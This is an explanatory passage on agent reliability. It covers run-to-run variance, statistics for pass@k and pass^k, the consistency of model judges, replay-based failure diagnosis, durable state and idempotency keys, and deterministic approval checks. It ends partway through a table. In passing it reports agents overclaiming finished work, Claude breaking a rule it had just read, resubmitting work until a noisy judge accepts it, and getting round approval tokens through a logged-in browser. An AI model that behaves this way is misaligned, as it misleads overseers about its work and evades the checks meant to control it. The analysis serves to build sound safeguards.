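Pairs of runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference was at token 5 with temperature 1 and at token 56 with temperature 0. In one pair at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the Django web framework, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. However, the position of the first different token doesn't show when a run's outcome was decided.

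Neither harness compacted its history, so the measured spread excludes the variation that summaries add. Compaction may well widen the spread, because Min and colleagues found that shrinking the context budget made many reliably solved tasks unreliable. Bjarnason and colleagues leave the effect of compaction on the spread to future work.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs make it possible to estimate pass@k and pass^k without assuming a success probability. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

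pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 when b is greater than a. A benchmark's figures are the averages over its tasks.

Suppose that 8 of 10 runs succeed and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 56/252, or about 0.22. Only two runs failed, so any five of the ten must include a success, and pass@5 is 1. That value is only an estimate, because five new runs could all fail.

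Treating 8/10 as the success probability and calculating 0.8⁵, which is 0.33, overestimates pass^5 on average. If the agent's true probability is 0.8, its true pass^5 is 0.33. Over many sets of ten runs, the formula above gives 0.33 on average, but raising each set's success rate to the fifth power gives 0.41, because this raises the estimate more in lucky sets than it lowers it in unlucky ones.

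DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per round in R2E-Gym, the harness it was trained with. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so more than half of its average score came from tasks it would not solve in all five attempts.

### How many rounds a comparison needs

The number of rounds needed depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. If the true difference between two agents is Δ and the standard deviation between rounds is σ, each agent needs about

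n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

rounds. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference between equally good agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real difference of size Δ in 80% of experiments. For a difference of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1.5,

n = 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² ≈ 8.8,

so each agent needs nine rounds. With only one round each, the same test would detect the difference about 15% of the time. The table gives the rounds per agent at the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues found.

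| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The developer needs to know σ before using the formula. One round can't provide an estimate of σ, so where the table lists one round as enough, the estimate has to come from earlier tests of a similar agent.

Large improvements are much easier to confirm than small ones. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents a computed diagnosis of each bug along with the bug report. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, the share of solved tasks rose from 48.5% to 70.9%. In repeated rounds, every round with the diagnosis solved significantly more tasks than every round without it. A 22-point gap is too large to plausibly be sampling noise, which can easily produce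 the two- or three-point gains that many papers report from single rounds.

### Uncertainty about the tasks

Nine rounds can show which agent is better on these 500 tasks. Whether it would also be better on other tasks of the same kind is a separate question, and more rounds on the same tasks do little to answer it. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of an agent's average score into two parts:

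variance of the average = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT).

Here n is the number of tasks and T is the number of runs per task. σ_b² measures how much the success rate differs between tasks, and σ_w² measures how much the result varies between runs of the same task. Increasing T shrinks only the σ_w² term.

GPT-5's results on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, show how much the first term can matter. Its accuracy was 44.2% over 64 runs of each question, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 28.1% to 60.4% because there were only 26 questions. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler formula that treats all the runs as independent. Here it would give an interval of only 2.4 points either side, far too narrow for any claim about other questions.

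A developer limited to 400 runs can estimate general ability most precisely by spreading them over as many tasks as possible. In one example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. However, one run per task can't measure consistency, so a developer who cares about pass^k still needs to repeat each task.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the difficulty of the tasks largely cancels out, and the comparison depends on the tasks where their results differ. McNemar's test uses only these. If n₁ tasks succeed only with the first agent and n₂ only with the second, the test calculates

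χ² = (|n₁ − n₂| − 1)² / (n₁ + n₂),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

Chance alone can make the outcomes of many tasks differ between runs. If a task has success probability p, two runs have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.11, so two rounds of the same agent should differ on roughly 110 tasks. If a new version gains 60 tasks and loses 50, its score rises by 2 points, but χ² is only 0.74. With 110 differing tasks, the new version would have to gain 66 and lose 44, an improvement of 4.4 points, for the test to be significant.

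### The intraclass correlation

Two agents can have the same average score but differ in consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

The ICC is 0 when every task has the same chance of success and all the variation is between runs, and 1 when each task either always succeeds or always fails. The next table gives the ICC of three agents from earlier examples, all with an average success rate of 80%.

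| Agent | Variance between tasks | Variance between runs | ICC | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task with probability 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always solves half, solves the others with probability 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Always solves 80%, never solves the rest | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

The ICC is harder to interpret when average scores differ. On the hardest GAIA questions it was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. But their figures imply that GPT-5 varied more between runs, with a variance of about 0.094 compared with 0.043 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o varied less because it solved only 6.6% of the questions and failed most of them every time. Its ICC was low because its success rate hardly differed from question to question. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting the variance between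 runs, which avoids this misreading.

On FRAMES, a set of questions that require information from several documents, the more accurate model varied more between runs. GPT-5 answered 77.3% correctly with an ICC of 0.496, while GPT-4o with web search answered 63.5% correctly with an ICC of 0.735.

Estimates from a few runs can also be misleading. GPT-4o's estimated ICC on the hardest GAIA questions fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64, so Mustahsan and colleagues recommend at least 32 runs for complex tasks. Much of the fall comes from their formula, though. It estimates the variance between tasks from the average result on each task, and an average of two runs still contains a lot of chance variation. The usual ICC formula subtracts this chance variation, so it should need fewer runs.

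### How repeatable are model judges?

Mustahsan and colleagues used a language model, o4-mini, to mark the answers, and didn't check whether it would mark the same answer the same way twice. Any change in its verdict would count as inconsistency in the agent. They expect this effect to be minimal, but judges differ widely in how consistently they mark.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature 0, with the model version held constant. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. All four models ran on one cloud platform, so the differences may partly reflect how the platform serves each model.

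Most of these changes canceled out in the overall rankings. With Gemini as the judge, the same models came top in all ten repetitions. The two Sonnet judges were less stable, and their top three or top five contained different models in about half of the pairs of repetitions. This averaging doesn't help a developer or an agent that receives one verdict on one piece of work.

Verdicts change most when two answers are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose 29 pairs of good answers and had two small OpenAI models judge each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority, and it took 11 votes to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. But the order of the answers changed at random between votes, and one judge tended to prefer whichever came first. Some of the apparent randomness was therefore position bias, which a fixed order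 would have hidden but not removed.

Other studies also found substantial disagreement between runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, was Qwen 3, which gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model that applied a marking scheme twice to 82 items reached the same verdict both times on 71 of them.

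The best result comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which examined 774 runs in which an agent had not read all the material it was supposed to. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent admitted this, didn't mention it, or claimed to have done the full job. Eight verdicts on the same transcript were unanimous in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Ordinary code had already handled the runs that needed no judgment, so the model had only one narrow question to answer. A recent model can evidently give quite repeatable verdicts when the question is well defined.

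Taking a majority of several votes helps least when a judge is close to evenly split, which is when it is most needed. If a judge favors one verdict 90% of the time, a majority of three votes will return that verdict 97% of the time. If it favors one verdict only 60% of the time, even a majority of 11 votes will return it only about 75% of the time. Repetition also can't correct a judge that is consistently wrong. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked about 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, and rerunning any one judge would not have revealed the disagreement.

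When a judge's verdicts vary between runs, an agent that uses the judge for feedback and resubmits its work until it passes can get faulty work accepted by chance. If the judge wrongly accepts a faulty piece of work 5% of the time and its verdicts are independent, the work has about a 40% chance of being accepted within ten attempts.

### What one failed run can show

Developers often improve an agent by changing its prompt or harness and checking which tasks now fail. Given the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found, they would see about 55 new failures in 500 tasks even if the change did nothing. They could then spend days explaining failures that would disappear in the next round of testing, and every explanation might sound plausible because each transcript contains a real mistake.

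*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often failures recur. Its agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late orders and recording damaged stock. The agents retried the task from each of 124 failed runs twice. In 78 cases they failed at least once more, and in the other 46 they succeeded both times.

The researchers then restarted those 78 failed runs, along with 65 successful ones, from a point partway through, five times each. At least four of the five continuations ended the same way as the original run for 62 of the failures (79%) but only 41 of the successes (63%). A successful run is therefore no more reliable as evidence than a failed one.

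A successful rerun after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose a developer thinks a new prompt is equally likely to raise the agent's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 or to do nothing. If the next run succeeds, the probability that the prompt helped rises only from 50% to 60%, because the old prompt would often have succeeded too. Five successes in a row would raise it to 88%.

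Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that someone reading a transcript can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurred in the same run. For example, a summary may have left out a condition in a run that failed for an unrelated reason. Tests of failure diagnosis can hide this weakness when they only compare a model's answer with a human's label. Canale and Soulis cite earlier work in which a rule that always blames the last step would score 67% to 96% on existing tests. In their own benchmark, forcing a strong model to make its correction at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

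### Comparing continuations from the same state

A better test keeps everything before the suspected cause the same. ReplayRCA does this in four steps:

1. A model reads the failed run and proposes one different action at one step.
2. The program restores the simulated shop to its state just before that step.
3. It carries out the new action, and the original agent continues five times.
4. It repeats the test with the agent's original action as a placebo, and the agent again continues five times.

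The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo, which removes any success the agent would have had just from another attempt. PAIR uses the same kind of comparison for summaries. Smytzek and colleagues used a diagnosis of another bug as the placebo and found that agents did about as well with it as with no diagnosis. This shows that the correct diagnosis helped because of its content rather than because it added text.

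Without a placebo, a repair can get credit for a recovery that happened by chance. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a method called DoVer accepts a repair if it succeeds in two of three replays. If the agent had a 50% chance of recovering anyway, a useless repair would pass this test half the time. With a 30% chance, it would still pass about 22% of the time.

Even with a placebo, a few continuations give only a rough estimate for a single failure. With five continuations of each kind and success rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 32 points. Averaging over ReplayRCA's 62 failures reduces this part of the error to about 4 points, but the failures also vary in how easy they are to repair. The best of 13 models improved success by 51.3 points over the placebo, clearly more than chance would explain. However, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models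 remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Individual summaries are just as hard to assess. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reanalyzed 590 compaction boundaries. When the continuations from each boundary were split in half, the two halves gave the same result only 55% of the time on whether the summary had increased errors and repeated calls, reduced them or made no difference. If a developer picks out the summaries that look worst in such data, those summaries will tend to look less harmful when tested again, because their poor results were partly due to chance.

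Another method takes less compute because it compares only the next decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) changes the context at a fixed point in the run and checks whether the model's decision improves, without continuing to the end. This avoids noise from later steps, but it can't show whether the better decision would have made the run succeed.

### When the restored state isn't the same

These comparisons are valid only if the program fully restores the earlier state. In another experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of an environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The files were identical and each copy started with the correct seed. All the restored copies of a state behaved alike, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved state didn't record how far the original run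 had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. When they saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

Comparing two restored copies with each other would have missed this fault, and so would checking the final result, which was the same in every case. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change an agent's decisions.

Small mismatches are common in practice. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs. With the documented settings, only 42 matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches this removed were in the printed expiry times of login tokens. When Liu and Lu compared only database changes and test results, 66 runs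 matched with the documented settings and 70 with the resets. A developer who only wants the same end state can probably ignore a different expiry time, but a model that reads the changed text might act differently.

Restoring the state also doesn't settle how to handle damage an error has already caused. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, a developer could remove the mistake from the agent's history, but the file would still be missing, which could never happen in a real run without the mistake in the history. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the developer has to go back to before the deletion.

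Whether a repair works also depends on which model continues the run. A repair that works for a strong model may be useless to the weaker one that will do the job. *Repairs for Whom?* cites a study in which a stronger model's estimates of whether a change would help agreed with the weaker model's results only 66% to 72% of the time.

### Retries and the price of repetition

Retries can succeed because runs vary, which is why DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 was so far above its average score. Bjarnason and colleagues found the largest gain from five attempts instead of one, 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym. That brought Devstral-2 to about 60%, below the 64% it reached in a single attempt with the simpler harness, so choosing a better harness can raise the score more than four retries do.

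These gains assume perfect selection. The benchmark's hidden tests identify the successful attempt, but a user may have only a model judge or a few tests of her own. If a wrong solution passes these checks, she may never see the correct one.

Repeating runs takes many tokens even for short tasks. The 60,000 trajectories used 25.6 billion tokens, an average of about 426,000 each. Detecting a 2-point difference between two agents would take nine rounds for each agent, a total of 9,000 runs and about 3.8 billion tokens.

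This problem is far worse for long tasks. A benchmark of 20 tasks has 1/25 as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified, so if each task's result varied as much between runs, the standard deviation of a round's score would be five times as large, or 7.5 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would then take about 220 rounds per agent, or 44,000 hours at 10 hours per run. Graded scores may vary less than pass-or-fail results, but the time required probably explains why Salle and colleagues used only two runs per task and setting. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise cut their runs per question from 64 to 8 for a costly research agent.

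Comparing continuations from a restored state can cost less than repeating whole runs. If a developer suspects that a compaction nine hours into a ten-hour run caused a problem, each continuation takes about one hour instead of ten. But the result applies only to that summary in that run, so the developer would need to test several runs before changing the compactor for all of them.

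## Where should an agent's state be kept?

Compaction can remove anything that exists only in an agent's context. A better compactor makes each loss less likely, but small risks add up over many compactions, and a harness crash can erase the whole context at once. Anything a run must not lose should therefore have an authoritative copy outside the context, which is treated as correct when a summary or the model's output differs from it. The harness can then shorten the working copy in the context because the original is still available.

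Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that lacked such a copy. The company's hosted agents originally ran in a single container, an isolated environment on a server. The container held the harness, the working files and the session history, so if it failed, the session was lost.

### What has to survive

In the earlier example, an agent is cleaning up an old code base and may not delete anything until the user confirms. If it had to start over with an empty context, it would need six kinds of information.

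| State | Example | Suitable store |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | the user's request, in her own words | task file |
| Standing rules | delete nothing until she confirms | rules file that the harness always loads |
| Finished work | 30 files checked, 12 marked as unused | version control and a structured task list |
| Decisions and reasons | keep the old parser, because one customer still uses it | decision log |
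| Failed attempts | removing a library broke the installer | progress file |
| Pending external actions | a question to another team, not yet answered | event log |

Only the user should be able to change the first two. If the agent can edit its own rules file, one mistaken edit can remove the condition, just as a bad summary can. The constraint extractor described earlier could fill this file automatically. The agent has to write down its own decisions and reasons, but the harness can record external actions using ordinary code, which does so every time.

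### Notes, task lists and version control

The simplest store is a text file that the agent writes and later reads. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of such files, which the model can view, create, edit, rename and delete. The harness carries out these operations like any other tool call, so the developer decides whether to store the notes on a disk or in a database. When the tool is on, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to record progress there, because "your context window might be reset at any moment". Anthropic recommends combining the tool with compaction and using it for information that must not be lost in the summary.

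Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of notes that carry over between Claude Code sessions. Users write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Each new session otherwise starts with an empty context.

A structured record can rule out vague claims such as "login mostly works", which free text allows. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) explains why the company added one. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, could not build a production-quality copy of the claude.ai website from a short request. It tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would see that some features worked and report that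 the whole project was finished.

Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different job from the rest. It writes a startup script, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, and saves everything in git, a version-control program. Each feature has a description, steps for testing it and a pass/fail field initially set to failing. Later sessions make incremental progress and leave structured updates. The list shows each new session that the job isn't finished, even if the website looks complete. According to a write-up of a conference talk by AI Engineer, the team preferred JSON, a strict data format, for the list because the model was less likely to make unwanted changes to it.

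Git stores versions of the files, each with a message about what changed. An agent can read the recent messages, compare two versions, or restore an old one after a failed repair. Git preserves the exact code in each saved version, but it doesn't record changes made since the last save, or any emails or payments.

These stores shouldn't all go straight into the context. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a software product with Codex and wrote none of the code by hand. The team first put all its guidance in one large file, which took up context needed for the task, went out of date and was hard to check. It then cut the file to about 100 lines and used it as a map to a directory of longer documents. The team also keeps a written plan for each complex task, with a log of progress and decisions, beside the code. A rule that applies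 at every step still belongs in the short file, because the agent may never open the others.

### Event logs and checkpoints

An event log records every message, tool call and result, whereas notes contain only what the agent chose to write down. The harness adds each event to the log as it happens and never changes earlier entries. In Anthropic's redesigned system, the log is kept outside both the harness and the container. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. If the container fails, the harness reports this to the model as a failed tool call, and can start a new container if the model retries the call.

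The log also lets the agent recover details lost in compaction, because in Anthropic's system it can reread the events before a particular action. It still has to know where to look, since the log of the 400-step run in the worked budget would contain about 1.4 million tokens. That may be one reason saving the full history to a file didn't raise scores in the experiments by Salle and colleagues.

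A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run's state at one moment. It is quicker to load than a long log, but it contains nothing that happened afterwards. According to the documentation for LlamaIndex's agent framework, steps that were complete when the program saved the state don't run again after a restart, while a step that was still in progress starts again from the beginning.

Suppose a harness saves a checkpoint every 20 steps. A crash at a random moment forces the agent to repeat about ten steps on average. If each repeated step has a 99% chance of producing the same action, as in the earlier example, all ten will match about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). In the other 10%, the agent takes a different path, but any emails it sent before the crash have already arrived.

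### Replaying the record instead of asking again

Durable execution reduces this problem by saving the outcome of each call as soon as it arrives:

1. When the program reaches a model or tool call, it checks whether the record already contains the outcome of that call in this run.
2. If not, it makes the call and saves the outcome before going on.
3. After a crash, the program runs again from an earlier point, often the very beginning.
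4. For every call with a saved outcome, it uses that outcome and makes no new call.
5. At the first call without one, it makes a real call, and the run continues normally.

If the program crashes after 200 calls, it can replay the saved replies in moments, getting the same answers without paying for them again. Saving replies is much safer than regenerating them, because servers can return different replies even at temperature 0. If the program asked the model again, it could get a different decision at call 30, and every result recorded after that call would follow from a decision the agent had not made in the new run.

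This works only if the program between the calls behaves the same way each time. If it checks the clock to decide whether to send a reminder, for example, a replay an hour later could take the other branch. LangChain addresses this in the documentation for LangGraph, its agent framework. Developers turn on a checkpointer, which saves the run's progress, and give each run an identifier so the program can find the right record. They also wrap file writes, calls to outside services and anything random in units called tasks. When the run resumes, LangGraph retrieves the results of completed tasks instead of running those tasks again.

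Workflow engines provide the same service for programs of all kinds, and developers can run an agent inside one. Temporal is one such engine, and its *LangGraph integration* explains how to run a LangGraph agent in it. Temporal preserves the run, so the developer doesn't need a separate database for checkpoints.

Saving outcomes doesn't restart a failed run, though. Restate argues that most agent frameworks handle only a small part of recovery, because they save the state but leave the caller to resume the run. Restate sells a workflow engine, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right about the gap. If a server fails while an agent is waiting for a user's approval, another program has to detect the failure and restart the run.

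### A payment interrupted by a crash

Replay can't help with a call that took effect but whose outcome was never recorded. Diagrid's *Durable Execution* gives the example of a program that charges a card and crashes before saving the result. On restart, the record looks the same as if the request had never been sent. If the program tries again, it may charge the card twice, and if it doesn't, the payment may never happen.

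A unique request key, usually called an idempotency key, resolves this. It is a label that the program attaches to a request and reuses whenever it repeats that request. Suppose an agent has to pay invoice 1187, for $400:

1. The harness saves the agent's decision, including the amount, the recipient and the key "pay-invoice-1187".
2. It sends the payment request with that key.
3. The payment service pays the $400 and stores the key together with the result.
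4. The harness crashes before it can save the reply.
5. After the restart, it finds a request without an outcome and sends exactly the same request again, with the same key.
6. The service recognizes the key, makes no payment and returns the first result, which the harness now saves.

The same procedure works wherever the crash happens.

| Moment of the crash | What the record contains | What the harness does | Payments in total |
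|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harness saves the request | nothing | asks the model for the next action | one, if the model again decides to pay |
| After saving, before sending | request only | sends the request | one |
| After the service pays | request only | sends the request, gets the first result back | one |
| After the harness saves the result | request and result | uses the saved result | one |

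The harness can't distinguish the second row from the third, but with a key it doesn't need to, provided the service honours the key. The service must store the key and the payment together, so that a crash in the service can't leave one recorded without the other. It must also keep the key for at least as long as the agent might retry.

The key should identify the intended effect. *Durable Agent Workflows Need Idempotency Before They Need Checkpoints*, a blog post, recommends giving each logical effect its own identity. If the harness built the key from the step number, an agent that went back to an older checkpoint could reach the payment at step 43 instead of 41, send a new key and pay twice. A key built only from the supplier's name would block next month's payment as a duplicate.

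Some services don't accept such keys, and a check on the agent's side can't fully replace them. The blog post *Durable Execution in LangGraph* describes an email campaign that checks whether a message has already gone out before sending it, and calls this exactly-once sending. But if the program crashes after sending an email and before recording it, the check finds nothing and the recipient gets a second copy. To avoid this, the harness would have to search the mailbox for the sent message or ask the user.

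### Restarting in order

Together, these stores allow an agent to restart with an empty context. The order of the steps matters:

1. **Load the rules.** The harness puts the user's request and standing rules into the context word for word, before the agent can call any tool.
2. **Read the state.** The agent reads the task list, the current plan and the latest notes. The harness searches the event log for requests without outcomes.
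3. **Verify the state against the environment.** The agent compares the notes with the actual files, starts the program and tests what the record lists as working. The harness resolves open requests by repeating them with their original keys. Both correct the record where it is wrong.
4. **Continue.** The agent picks one unfinished item, works on it and updates the record once it has passed its test.

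The rules come first because even checking the environment can break them, for instance if a startup script deletes old files. Verification comes before any new work because a feature built on a broken one is harder to repair.

Anthropic recommends a similar routine for software projects: reading the notes at the start of each session and updating them at the end. A session that crashes never reaches its final update, so it is safer to update the notes after every item. Compaction has the same effect on the model as a restart, so a harness could repeat the first two steps each time it replaces the history with a summary.

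### When the record is wrong

An agent's notes can go out of date. If the user moves files overnight, yesterday's list of unused files may be wrong this morning. A note is easier to check if it names the git commit it refers to, because the agent can then list everything that has changed since. At OpenAI, automated checks test whether the project's documents are up to date, and an agent runs regularly to find documents that no longer match the code and propose corrections. Anthropic suggests periodically deleting memory files that haven't been read for a long time. This works for old research notes, but it could also delete a rule that rarely applies.

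Mistakes are more dangerous in a file than in the context. Compaction might drop a false claim that a test passed, but a progress file carries it into every new session. In a later account of its harness work, Anthropic describes an agent that wrote a plan for other agents to carry out. The developer had it leave out detailed technical instructions because any error in them would spread through the whole build. Existing code can spread errors too. According to Lopopolo, Codex copied poor patterns already in the repository, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up until it gave the job to background agents that ran regularly.

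One remedy is to record the evidence with the claim. If an agent writes "the login test passed at version 4f2a" instead of "login is finished", the next session can check the claim rather than having to trust it. Anthropic advises marking a feature as complete only after an end-to-end test.

A correct file has no effect if its contents never reach the model, so the harness should load the most important files itself instead of relying on the agent to open them. Anthropic's memory tool also cuts off the display of files longer than 16,000 characters, so the agent won't see a rule near the end unless it requests the rest. An agent may also break a rule it has read. In *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a user describes Claude opening the correct rules file and then immediately breaking one of its rules.

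Two copies of the state can also disagree, especially when several agents write to the same file. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran into this problem with hundreds of agents on one project. The agents claimed tasks in a shared file, and each was supposed to lock the file while changing it. Some failed to release the lock or changed the file without it. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because most were waiting for the lock.

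Cursor then let every agent read freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. If two agents read version 7 and one saves version 8, the other must reread the file before it can write. Lin found this simpler and more robust, although the agents still avoided difficult tasks until Cursor divided them into planners and workers.

Version numbers can't resolve a conflict between different stores, so the developer has to decide in advance which store is authoritative for each kind of information. This could be the repository for a file's contents, the payment service's record for a payment, and the user's message for permission to delete something. If the progress file lists the deletions as approved but the event log contains no message from the user approving them, the agent has to ask the user.

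### What developers have measured

The argument for keeping state outside the context rests mainly on how agents work, because the developers' accounts contain very few controlled comparisons. Lopopolo reports about a million lines of code, roughly 1,500 merged changes and an estimate that the work took a tenth of the usual time, but no second team worked without the documents. Cursor's agents wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in about a week, also without a comparison.

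Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) reports that its long-running agents proposed much larger code changes than its other agents did, and that users accepted those changes about as often. But the long-running agents also waited for approval of a plan and checked one another's work, and users may have given them different tasks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stored state.

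Anthropic's move to a separate event log cut the median wait for a session's first output by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile by over 90%, because containers started only when an agent needed one. Anthropic gives no figures on how often sessions recovered from crashes or whether the agents did better work. In another test, Anthropic gave the same request for a game-making program to a single agent and to a group of three that communicated through files. Only the group's version had a playable game, but it cost more than 20 times as much. The test used only one request and changed several things at once.

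Anthropic's internal search evaluation, mentioned earlier, comes closest to a direct test. Clearing old tool results gave a 29% gain, and adding the memory tool raised it to 39%. If both gains are relative to the same baseline, adding the notes improved on clearing alone by about 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic reports no result for the memory tool by itself.

The independent evidence is clearer for keeping work in files than for keeping notes. Late in the coding runs of *CompAct-Bench*, the updated repository helped agents far more than the summary did. In *Vending-Bench*, agents broke down even though they could store notes.

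Better models may also make some of these measures unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic cleared the context between sessions and passed on a written handoff. Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so Anthropic dropped the resets. But even a perfect model would need a saved payment request, because it can't know whether a payment went through if the reply never reached its context.

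## Which checks can be made deterministic?

An agent that varies from run to run can still be safe if ordinary code decides which of its actions take effect. The model may propose deleting an email on one run and archiving it on the next, but the mailbox changes only if the proposal passes the checks. A deterministic check always gives the same result for the same state. If it reads the tool call, the files or the database rather than the agent's context, a bad summary in that context can't change the result. But code can enforce only the rules that someone has written down, and those rules may be wrong.

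### The form of a tool call

The first check compares the model's call with the tool's schema, which lists the arguments and their types. The harness does this before the tool runs. The check catches a tool name that doesn't exist, a missing argument, or a word where the tool needs a number. It misses any mistake in a call that fits the schema, such as deleting the wrong email.

Malformed tool calls may be a small part of the problem. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added a schema check to 200 tasks from a function-calling benchmark, and the check never rejected a call. In their airline customer-service tests, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

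### Permission and approval

Permission rules limit which tools, folders and accounts an agent can use. Approval rules block an action until a person confirms it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a harness that scans the code an agent has written for calls to sensitive tools and, if it finds any, waits for someone's approval before running the code.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a host application runs the model and a server provides the tools. Either can ask the user to approve a destructive call, according to *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026). But if the host can't relay the server's question, the standard doesn't specify whether the server should proceed or refuse. If the server proceeds and the host doesn't ask either, the call runs without approval. Requiring an argument such as "confirmed: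 true" doesn't prevent this, because the model fills it in.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval: someone who has taken control of the agent must not be able to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that runs. European payment rules similarly require that the code a customer enters be valid only for the amount and payee she has seen.

An email agent can meet both conditions with an approval token. Suppose that the user wants to confirm every deletion:

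1. The agent submits a list of 40 emails it would like to delete. This creates a request and changes nothing.
2. The user's interface fetches the senders and subjects from the mailbox itself, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.
3. If she approves, the interface issues a token signed with a key that the agent can't read. The token names the action and the 40 emails, expires after ten minutes and works once.
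4. The delete tool checks the signature, the expiry time and the list. If anything doesn't match, it deletes nothing.

If a summary drops the user's instruction and the agent calls the delete tool directly, the call fails because it has no token. It would have failed for the same reason in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues. The call also fails if the agent writes "the user has approved" in its own notes or adds a 41st email to the list.

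The token doesn't help if the user approves the list without reading it. It also only prevents deletions through routes that require it. If the agent can open the mailbox in a browser where the user is logged in, it can delete emails there without the token, so the developer has to close or guard every other route.

### The state before and after an action

Some rules depend on the current state of the environment. For example, an airline may allow a cancellation only for certain fares, or only before the first flight. A precondition check, often called a gate, looks up the relevant facts before the action runs and rejects the action if the rule isn't met.

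Reddy and colleagues tested gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request and the airline's rules appear only in the agent's instructions. With four coded gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same in 15 further runs per task. The share of tasks solved in all five runs (pass^5) rose even more, from 8.0% to 26.0%.

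Reading the database helps, for example, when a user gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. With the gates, agents handled one such task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most 1 in 16 without them.

However, the gates varied in quality. The table covers the five that Reddy and colleagues audited, including the basic-economy gate, which was not one of the four in the main test.

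| Rule | Calls rejected | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
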